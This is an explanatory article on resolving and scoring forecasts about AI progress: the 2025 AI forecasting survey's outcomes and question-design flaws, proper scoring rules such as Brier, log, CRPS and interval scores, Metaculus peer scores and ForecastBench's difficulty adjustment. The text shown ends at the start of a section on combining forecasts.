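| Indicator | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
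|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI risk level: cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance of Medium or higher | Yes |
| OpenAI risk level: model autonomy | Low | 65% chance of Medium or higher | Yes |
| OpenAI risk level: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | 30% chance of High or higher | Yes |
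| OpenAI risk level: persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of High or higher | None (category removed) |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.45% | 2% | about 0.625% |

### When the measure changes

OpenAI replaced its rating framework in April 2025. Two of the four risk questions had already resolved, because the company had rated its Deep Research system Medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium for autonomy. The new framework had no persuasion category, so the organisers could not resolve the persuasion question. In May they expected to cancel the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks too, since OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. They eventually resolved it as Yes. Under the old framework, a model was High if it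 gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard.

That resolution is defensible, but respondents could not have predicted it from the question. Printing the definition of High in the question would have helped, as would adding a rule such as "If OpenAI replaces the framework, we will use the closest successor category. If there is none, three named judges will apply the definition above." The judges could then also have ruled on persuasion, though with less evidence than OpenAI had.

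Cancelling a question is simpler, but it can change the best forecast. Suppose a rating would reach High in 40 cases out of 100, and the company would abolish the category in half of those 40 cases and in none of the others. The question would survive in 80 cases, and the answer would be Yes in 20 of them. A forecaster who knows the cancellation rule should therefore say 25%, although the underlying risk is 40%. There is no sign that OpenAI dropped persuasion to avoid a High rating, but question writers should consider this possibility when a question depends on a company's reports about itself.

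OSWorld caused a different problem when its maintainers released a revised version under nearly the same name, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. A commenter on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* then compared scores on the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the revision, while OpenAI's computer-using agent had scored 36% on the original and only about 31% on the revision, so no single adjustment could convert one score into the other. Lifland said he would use his best estimate of the score on the original version, or else cancel the question. By the time the market resolved in January 2026, traders understood that scores on the revised version counted.

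Epoch AI first published the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. Traders had noticed that the leaderboard's default view showed only one kind of entry, which may be how someone missed the higher score. The correction raised the survey's error from about 6 points to nearly 13. It also moved the best AI score from below the human average of 72.4% to just above it, and would have changed the winning range on Manifold from 60–70% to 70–80%.

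The question should have specified the benchmark version, whether systems built from several models counted, and the day on which the full leaderboard would be read. It also needed a rule for revisions to the benchmark. A later Manifold market on OSWorld-Verified resolves as "N/A" if the maintainers substantially modify or discontinue the benchmark. That rule is clear enough, but it would have ended the survey's question in July. To keep the question open, an organiser could switch to the new version and publish the scores of a few older systems on both versions, so that readers can see how the change affected scores.

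### Incomplete and late tests

The RE-Bench question was about the score on the original seven tasks, but the recorded outcome of 1.13 comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five. If the model had made no progress on the two missing tasks, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If the missing tasks were the two with the highest estimated maximum scores and the model had reached both maximums, the average would have been 1.53. The forecast of 1.1 was close to the recorded outcome, but how close it was to the seven-task average is unknown.

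A similar gap in Cybench made little difference. Anthropic had implemented 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. Depending on the missing task, the full score would have been 80% or 82.5%. A rule could distinguish the two cases by accepting a partial score if the missing tasks could not change it by more than, say, three points, and otherwise comparing it with a starting value for the same tasks.

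Epoch AI says that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench if anyone had tested them. New models often come out weeks before independent testers can report on them, so a question that counts only scores published by a deadline partly measures how quickly the testers work. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* avoids this by requiring a model to be out by 31 August 2026 but keeping the market open for two more months so that METR can test it.

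### What counts as a fair attempt

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it may use. The survey's general rule was that AI systems must not have an unfair advantage over the people they are compared with, so for most benchmarks it banned picking the best of several automatically marked answers. RE-Bench was exempt because, as Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* explains, the human participants could also see their scores while they worked.

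The rule that the AI must not cost more than human work was harder to apply. When o3 came out, a user on Manifold asked Lifland how he would resolve the FrontierMath question if it closed at the end of 2024. OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3, with a lower bar at 8%, but had not disclosed the cost of either score. Lifland guessed that the AI cost $20 per problem at 8% and $10,000 at 25%, while human work would cost $200 and $1,000. He assumed that costs grow exponentially with the score, which made the two equal at about 16%, and he gave that as the answer. He then lowered his guesses for the AI to $7 and $1,200, which raised the answer to 24% even though o3's test results had not changed.

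For 2026, the organisers spelled out the method for estimating the human cost, which people previously had to guess, although the estimates themselves are still open to dispute. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems that would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 for people to solve, and an AI solves three. The resolver adds up the costs of the three cheapest problems, for a total of $600. The resolver then adds $300, the cost of the most expensive of those three, for each of the seven unsolved problems, which comes to another $2,100. Running the AI on the whole test may therefore cost up to $2,700.

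It also matters who runs the test. The 24% starting value for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own evaluation, whereas the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. Some Manifold users thought a company's score was useless for comparison if nobody else's model had been tested in the same way, while others thought a system that used more computing power was still a real system. Either view can work as a rule if the question writer chooses it before the forecasts come in and applies it to the starting value too.

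### Starting values and a moving target

Many people forecast by taking the current value and adding a plausible amount of growth, so an error in the starting value carries over into the forecast. The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because the organisers had missed a test by the US AI Safety Institute in which OpenAI's o1 scored 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, cutting the error from 20 points to 10.

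The revenue question had an outdated starting value. "Annualised revenue" is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of the year, and $0.1 billion for xAI in November. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion. On that calculation, the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the forecast's shortfall.

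Respondents could have noticed the problem, because the survey gave the date of each figure. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion in the ten months to August 2024. At that growth rate, it would reach about $18 billion sixteen months later, in December 2025. Anthropic's had grown from $0.1 billion to a projected $1 billion in fifteen months, and would reach about $6 billion after another year at that rate. The total would be nearly $25 billion. An organiser could make this easier by estimating every starting value for the day the survey opens, or by asking how many times larger revenue will be after twelve months.

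Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Cotra misread the question this way, and Cotra's forecast of $17 billion was close to total revenue for 2025. But Cotra concluded that the misreading probably had little effect on the forecast, which came from multiplying the survey's starting value. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used annualised revenue, two clearly used the full year, and 22 were vague. A worked example in the question, such as "$2 billion in December counts as $24 billion", would have prevented most misreadings.

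OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. Epoch AI found that the early group's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percentage points too low and the later group's was about 10 points too high. These errors offset each other, so the overall median of 40% was almost exactly right. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been one of its worst.

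The announcement also caused confusion about the starting value for SWE-bench Verified. The organisers updated the survey's reference figures after several weeks, and some respondents based their forecasts on o3's score of 71.7%. But Binksmith and colleagues say that this score did not count under their rules, because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best qualifying score in December was 62%. This confusion may partly explain why the median forecast was 7 points too high.

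Organisers can limit how much a model announcement distorts the results by keeping the survey open for a few days instead of seven weeks, letting people revise their answers, and publishing separate medians for before and after any major announcement. AI Digest compared the two groups, which makes the leaderboard easier to interpret. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among those who had answered before o3 was announced.

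### Why the benchmark forecasts came out better

Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on everything else. They underestimated revenue by almost half and thought it unlikely that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it rose only slightly. Their ranges, which were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, followed a similar pattern. The true value fell inside 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified and 77% for FrontierMath, compared with 58% for revenue. The exception was Cybench, a benchmark on which 70% of the ranges contained the true value, slightly fewer than the 73% for public concern.

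Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. This is plausible for the risk ratings, which had only four levels and a short history. Some respondents also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks. The explanation is less convincing for revenue, since the survey's own figures pointed to about $25 billion.

The respondents' background may have mattered too. People who work in AI follow benchmarks closely, and they may assume that everyone else finds AI as important as they do. Some who forecast that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the top problem expected job losses and safety fears to raise the figure. But the respondents' enthusiasm for AI cannot explain why they underestimated its revenue. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* included the same questions, and the eight people who had answered the revenue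 question by February 2025 had a median forecast of $16.3 billion, almost the same as the respondents' median. Both groups may have relied on the same outdated figures.

Another explanation is that several companies work directly on raising benchmark scores and publish them when they succeed, so a forecaster can expect the scores to rise. By contrast, revenue also depends on customers, and public concern depends on other news. Epoch AI mentions that companies optimise for SWE-bench Verified, although this was the one benchmark on which the median forecast was too high.

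The difference between the benchmark and revenue forecasts may also be smaller than it looks. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, which limits the possible error, but revenue has no ceiling. Respondents foresaw about two-thirds of the growth in revenue, measured in doublings from the survey's starting value, and 27 of the 47 points gained on Cybench, or 57%. The FrontierMath result depended heavily on the mixture of early and late answers, and the RE-Bench outcome came from an incomplete test. Other forecasters have done badly on benchmarks. The median expert in one LEAP survey predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, and the Forecasting Research Institute soon judged this substantially too low.

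The survey gives little support for the idea that AI is on track to reach high-level machine intelligence by 2030. AI Futures Project noted that this would be a naive reading of the results, since respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. But respondents who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much evidence those scores provide about AI replacing human workers.

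### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. The new rules address several problems from 2025. They name Lifland as the judge, describe what happens if a benchmark changes, and allow him to count a model that was released in 2026 but tested later.

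Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses an index that combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. A mistake in one benchmark therefore matters less, and Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. But a new method could change the scores. Under the question's rules, Lifland will use the latest official scores, but may adjust them or call the question ambiguous if their meaning changes. The best score at the end of 2025 was 154, and the index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, which would take it to between 169 and 170 by the end of 2026. In April 2026, traders gave roughly a 73% chance that it would reach at least 170.

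Another survey question asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes when the survey opened. If it rose to 19 hours in a year, it would have grown by a factor of 3.9, or nearly two doublings, giving a doubling time of about six months. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* shows the choices, from under 3 months to over 7. The resolver calculates the doubling time from a line fitted through all the record-setting models of the previous twelve months, so one unusual measurement has less effect. But a doubling time is also harder to understand. One trader correctly calculated the number of doublings in a year, then wondered whether the result was a number of months.

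METR has already revised its method once, which raised some of the figures for late 2025 and made later growth look slower. The rules allow a new set of METR tasks to be used if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. This provision may be needed, because Cotra wrote that METR would have to create new tasks to measure accurately even a record of 24 hours, her median forecast for the end of 2026.

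The best score on FrontierMath's harder Tier 4 in December 2025 was 18.8%, according to Manifold. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave no separate number for Tier 4 and expected whatever score the Epoch Capabilities Index implied. Cotra's median forecast for the index was 169, which seemed to correspond to about 85% on the original tiers, up from 40.7% at the end of 2025. Cotra expected the actual score on those tiers to be nearer 80%, because progress probably slows as a benchmark approaches its maximum.

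The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $30.5 billion in December 2025, and Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, though it warned that growth often slows as companies get larger.

The revenue total is now harder to define. SpaceX has acquired xAI, so the resolver may have to estimate xAI's share of a much larger business. OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud platforms differently, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, OpenAI records $80 and Anthropic records $100. Adding the two companies' figures mixes two definitions of revenue, and the effect increases with Anthropic's share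 of the total. A better question would specify which definition to use and how to convert the other company's figure.

To measure public opinion, the organisers added the YouGov poll and subtracted the share of Americans who think AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits from the share who think the opposite. The last result before the survey was −11 points. Cotra used a different poll, by David Shor, in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by about 4 points. The two polls covered about the same time, so if a question didn't name the poll, even whether the balance of opinion was positive would be unclear.

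Of these indicators, uplift is the closest to the original concern about AI speeding up its own development, and the hardest to settle. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues list widely varying estimates of current uplift. A METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low, since people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in coding at 4 times on average. The forecasters chose an estimate of 2 times. An uplift question therefore has to specify whose work is measured, on which tasks and by what method, because changing the method can change the answer more than a year of progress would.

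## Scoring forecasts

Once a question has resolved, the organiser can score the forecasts using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose three forecasters answered the question "Will an AI system score at least 60% on this benchmark by 31 December?" Ana gave a probability of 90%, Ben 60% and Cara 30%. The event happened, so Ana should get the best score and Cara the worst. The choice of rule determines how far apart their scores are and whether they had a reason to give forecasts that differed from what they believed.

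### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Ana forecast 90%, Ben 60% and Cara 30%. The event happened, so Ana scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, Ben scores 0.16 and Cara scores 0.49. If it had not happened, Ana would have scored 0.81, Ben 0.36 and Cara 0.09.

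Some organisations follow the original version of the rule and add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. The Good Judgment Project's figures given earlier, 0.25 for superforecasters and 0.46 for untrained people, are on this doubled scale, so they need to be halved before being compared with the scores in this section.

Squaring matters because the plain distance between forecast and outcome, though easier to understand, rewards exaggeration. If Ben believes an event has a 60% chance and says so, he has a 60% chance of being 0.4 away and a 40% chance of being 0.6 away, for an expected distance of 0.48. If he says 100% instead, his expected distance falls to 0.40.

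Under the Brier score, he does best by being honest. Let q be the probability he believes and p the probability he reports. His expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what he reports. Since (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, his expected score is lowest when he reports exactly what he believes. If he believes the probability is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 90% gives 0.33.

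A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can do no better in expectation than to report their true beliefs, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. John McCarthy first stated the general idea clearly in 1956.

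### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Ana scores ln(0.9), or −0.11, Ben scores −0.51 and Cara scores −1.20. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. This rule is also strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q.

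The log score and the Brier score differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. The log score improves by about 0.009 if the event happens, but falls from −4.6 to −6.9 if it doesn't. The Brier score hardly changes when the event doesn't happen, going from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

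The choice between the Brier and log scores can change which forecaster scores better. For example, suppose one forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 12% for a long series of events that each have a 5% chance of happening. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.050 against 0.052, because 0.1% is closer to 5% than 12% is. The second has the better average log score, −0.23 against −0.35, because the log score penalizes the first heavily each time an event happens. All proper rules rank a perfect forecaster first, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this kind of disagreement can persist however much data there is.

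An organiser should choose a scoring rule according to which mistakes matter. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main aims is to forecast unlikely events with serious consequences, where the difference between a 5% and a 0.1% chance is important. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is easier to explain and limits how much one very bad forecast can damage a long record.

### Scores for quantities

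If the question asks for the benchmark score itself, the forecast is a distribution over possible values. Any exact value on a continuous scale has zero probability, so the log score uses the probability density at the actual result, measured here per percentage point.

Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast with bell curves centred on 60%. Ana's 80% range runs from 56% to 64% and Ben's from 45% to 75%. If the result is 62%, Ana gave it a density of about 10% per point and Ben about 3%, so Ana scores better. If the result is 72%, Ben gave it about 2% per point and Ana less than 0.01%, so Ben scores much better. The table compares them on this score and two others.

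| Score | Ana, result 62 | Ben, result 62 | Ana, result 72 | Ben, result 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the density (higher is better) | −2.3 | −3.4 | −9.4 | −3.9 |
| Continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) | 1.2 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Interval score for the 80% range (lower is better) | 8 | 30 | 88 | 30 |

The logarithm is necessary because a rule that rewarded the density itself at the result would be improper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how badly such a rule can distort forecasts. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, each based on five runs of a weather model, and looked for the width of bell curve that gave the best average score. The real errors were about one and a half times as large as the spread of the five runs. Curves 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as that spread scored best under four proper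 rules. The plain density gave its best score to curves one-twentieth as wide as the spread, so anyone trying to maximise it would have claimed near-certainty.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. It is the Brier score for the forecaster's implied probability that the result will be at or below a threshold, added up over all possible thresholds. Suppose someone forecasting a percentage gives a 50% chance to exactly 50 and a 50% chance to exactly 70, and the result is 60. For thresholds between 50 and 70, the implied probability is 50%, so the Brier score is 0.25 at each, which adds up to 5 over the 20 points. Outside that range the forecast is certain and correct, which adds nothing, so the CRPS is 5 percentage points.

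The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a single-number forecast is its absolute error, so an organiser can compare people who gave one number with people who gave distributions. The CRPS also gives credit for being close, whereas the log score depends only on the density at the actual result. Under the log score, a forecaster who put nearly all the probability one point away gets no more credit than one who put it thirty points away.

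The interval score is designed for surveys that collect a range instead of a whole distribution, as AI Digest's and many others do. It is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the result falls outside. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range. Ana's range is 8 points wide and misses the result of 72 by 8 points, so she scores 8 + 80 = 88. Ben scores 30 for any result from 45 to 75. Ana's narrow range scores better than Ben's unless the result is more than 2.2 points outside it. The multiplier of ten applies when the forecaster leaves a 10% chance on each side of the range. For a 95% range, the multiplier is 40, since a miss should be rarer.

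Under all three rules, Ana scores better than Ben if the outcome is 62 and worse if it is 72, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise her overconfidence. Under the log score, Ben's lead at 72 is about five times Ana's lead at 62. Under the CRPS, it is less than twice her lead.

Judging ranges only by how often they contain the truth and how narrow they are can be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery compared methods of setting 95% ranges in a simulation with 100,000 forecasts. Two of the methods captured the truth about 95% of the time, and one of them had narrower ranges on average (3.79 against 4.00). But its average interval score was worse (10.64 against 9.55) because its ranges shrank to a single point when outcomes were hardest to predict.

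Scores are also hard to compare across questions with different units, because an error of 5 could mean five percentage points or five billion dollars. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compares AI forecasting systems using a weighted interval score, which combines scores for several forecast ranges, divided by the size of the true answer. An error of $3 billion on a true answer of $30 billion then counts the same as an error of 5 percentage points on a true answer of 50%.

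### Baseline, peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score. A raw log score on a yes-or-no question is never positive, which confused users, so the site compares each forecast with something else. The table gives the results for the original question, on which the event happened.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
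| Ana | 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 | +75 |
| Ben | 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | +26 | +14 |
| Cara | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | −74 | −90 |

The baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question, an equal share for each option on a multiple-choice question, and a flat distribution for a quantity. Metaculus rescales the log score so that matching chance earns 0 and a perfect yes-or-no forecast earns 100. The worst possible score on a yes-or-no question is −897, for someone who gave 0.1% to an event that happened.

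The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the others, multiplied by 100. Ana's log score is −0.11, which is 0.75 higher than the others' average of (−0.51 − 1.20)/2, or about −0.86, so her peer score is +75. The three peer scores sum to zero because any lead one forecaster has over another raises the first one's score and lowers the second one's by the same amount. If the event had not happened, Ana would have scored −167, Ben +41 and Cara +125.

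A head-to-head score compares two forecasters or teams in the same way, and organisers use it to compare bots with professional forecasters. If the event happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one side's probability divided by the other's. Ana scores 100 × ln(0.9/0.6), or +41, against Ben, and +110 against Cara. Her peer score of 75 is the average of these two scores.

If everyone gives 99% to an event that then happens, they all get a baseline score of nearly +99 and a peer score of 0. The peer score therefore adjusts for easy questions, but it also depends on who else takes part. Without Cara, Ben's peer score would have been −41 instead of +14. The Community Prediction usually has a positive peer score, because an aggregate tends to beat most of the people who contribute to it. A user can therefore do fairly well by copying it, which is why it is hidden at first on many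 tournament questions.

### Averaging over time

A forecast is usually easier to make the day before a question closes than a year earlier, because most of the evidence has arrived. Suppose a question about the best benchmark score on 31 December opens on 1 January. One person says 70% on the first day and never changes it. Another waits until 1 December, when published results have almost settled the question, and says 99%. The event happens. If the organiser scores only final forecasts, the late forecaster gets a better Brier score (0.0001) than the early one (0.09), even though the early forecast was probably harder and more useful.

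Metaculus deals with this by averaging each person's score over the whole time the question was due to be open. A forecast stands until the user replaces it, and any time before the first forecast counts as 0. In this example, the early forecaster earns a baseline score of +49 for the full year. The latecomer earns almost +99, but for only one of the twelve months, so their average is about +8.

The site's example shows how a changing forecast is scored. On a question open for five days, a user makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, leaves it unchanged on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. The event happens. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

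Questions that can end early need a further rule. For example, a question about whether an AI will pass some test within ten days resolves Yes as soon as one does, but can resolve No only at the end. If a user forecasts 90% on the first day, an AI passes that evening, and the average covers only the time until then, the first day's score of +85 counts in full. If no AI passes, the first day's score of −232 counts for only a tenth of the average. Users would therefore gain by exaggerating the chance of Yes at the start. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as 0, so the first day counts for a tenth of the average either way.

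Time-averaged scores reflect how long forecasters take part as well as how accurate they are, so an accurate forecaster who joins late gets a small score. An organiser can compare accuracy more cleanly with a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. By default, Metaculus uses the moment when it reveals the Community Prediction.

### When people answer different questions

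An average Brier score also depends on which questions a person chose to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone who wants a low average should sometimes skip a question even when they know the exact probability. For example, if their average is 0.09, they should skip an event with a true probability of 30%, because even a forecast of exactly 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. They should answer only if the probability is below 10% or above 90%. Reporting their true belief still gives them the best expected score on any question they answer, but they have a reason to avoid uncertain questions, which are often the ones where a forecast would be most useful.

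Brier scores can depend far more on the questions than on who answers them. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) analysed the scores of seven language models and found that 85.2% of the variation came from the question and 0.5% from the model. The second figure is imprecise because there were only seven models, but a forecaster given easier questions could still outscore a better one.

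The safest way to compare forecasters is to use only questions they all answered. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a new forecasting program against others, including xAI's Grok 4.20, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the questions both had answered, Murphy's program led Grok by 1.4 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap between their overall averages was 2.8 points, but those averages covered different questions: Murphy's program averaged 73.3 over two sets, and Grok averaged 70.5 on the one set it had answered.

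If forecasters have few questions in common, the organiser has to estimate how hard each question was. *Evolving with Open Worlds* takes each system's Brier score and subtracts the average for all the systems that answered the question, much like a peer score. *An IRT forecasting model* uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and people's ability at the same time.

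### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems and people. It releases a new set of yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" taken from prediction platforms, and half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. At first, everyone was given the same questions, so *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) could use ordinary Brier scores. If a model skipped a question, the paper filled in the crowd's forecast or 50%, depending on the type of question. But the superforecasters answered only one set, in July 2024, and newer models have answered different ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) introduced the difficulty-adjusted Brier score to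 compare forecasters who answered different questions.

On market questions, a forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the question's difficulty, which is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 90% scored 0.01, so their adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. If the price was only 20% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 40% scored 0.36, so their adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The second forecaster has a much worse Brier score but gets more credit because they beat the market by a larger margin.

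ForecastBench then averages the adjusted scores and adds the average difficulty of all its market questions, which turns the result back into something like an ordinary Brier score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reproduces this calculation for the superforecasters. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of about 0.0596.

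Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown this as a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who predicts every outcome with certainty and is always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The square root of 0.0596 is about 0.244, so the superforecasters' index on market questions was 75.6. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that does not is on the correct side each time but has an index of 51.

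Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but a reader noticed that for a single question it is equivalent to the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and published a correction. The leaderboard's order is unaffected because the index is calculated from each forecaster's average score and gives the same ranking.

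Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores. It treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Suppose that on one set of questions, model A averages 0.10 and model B averages 0.14. On a second set, B averages 0.20 and model C averages 0.17. A is 0.04 better than B and C is 0.03 better than B, so ForecastBench estimates that A is 0.01 better than C, although A and C never answered the same question. The overall score gives equal weight to market and dataset questions.

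In the institute's simulations, as Dominus reports them, rankings from the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. The adjustment relies on a forecaster's advantage over the market being about the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market on hard ones. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so people who happened to get hard questions look slightly better than they should. The bias was tiny for the superforecasters, because their mix of questions was not unusually easy or hard.

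A market index should also be compared with the score for copying the market price, because the models and the superforecasters saw a price that was ten days old on the day forecasts were due. Dominus calculated that submitting that price would give an index of about 71. An index of 75.6 is therefore about 25 points better than guessing but fewer than five points better than copying.

Readers also can't safely compare index values from different months. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. It fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the questions to everybody's score, and that average had risen by more than a third. The score before this addition is better for tracking a forecaster over time, and the superforecasters' stayed at −0.0173.

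The comparison also weakens as the chain of shared questions gets longer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute cautioned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

### What a score leaves out

A scoring rule doesn't measure whether the questions were worth asking. A forecaster can score very well by predicting next month's benchmark results, even if nobody would change a decision because of them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that no benchmark tests the earlier work of deciding what to ask. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point also applies to human tournaments. An organiser can give important questions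 more weight, provided the weights are fixed before anyone knows the answers. The weights are still the organiser's opinion about what matters, and the score will look just as precise if that opinion is wrong.

An average score can also hide that one surprise decided the contest. Suppose two people forecast the same twenty events, of which nineteen happen. One says 99.9% every time and the other says 90% every time. The bolder forecaster does better on nineteen of the twenty questions. Yet their average Brier scores are practically equal, at 0.0499 and 0.0500, and the cautious forecaster wins on the average log score, with −0.22 against −0.35. If the twentieth event had also happened, the bolder forecaster would have won under either rule.

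The averages cannot show whether the bolder forecaster was reckless or unlucky. If each event had a 99.9% chance, a miss among twenty would occur only about 2% of the time, which is a reason to suspect recklessness. But if all twenty questions depended on the same model being released on time, the miss might be the only independent piece of evidence in the set. An organiser can publish the score on every question and recalculate the ranking without the question that affected it most. If the winner changes, the ranking depends largely on one event.

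## Combining many forecasts into one

Scores show who forecast well, but only after the questions resolve. Until then, a reader who wants to know how likely an event is needs one number, which the organiser has to compute from forecasts that may disagree widely. Suppose five people forecast whether an AI system will pass some test by the end of the year, and answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%. Common rules for combining these give results from 19% to 40%.

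### The main rules

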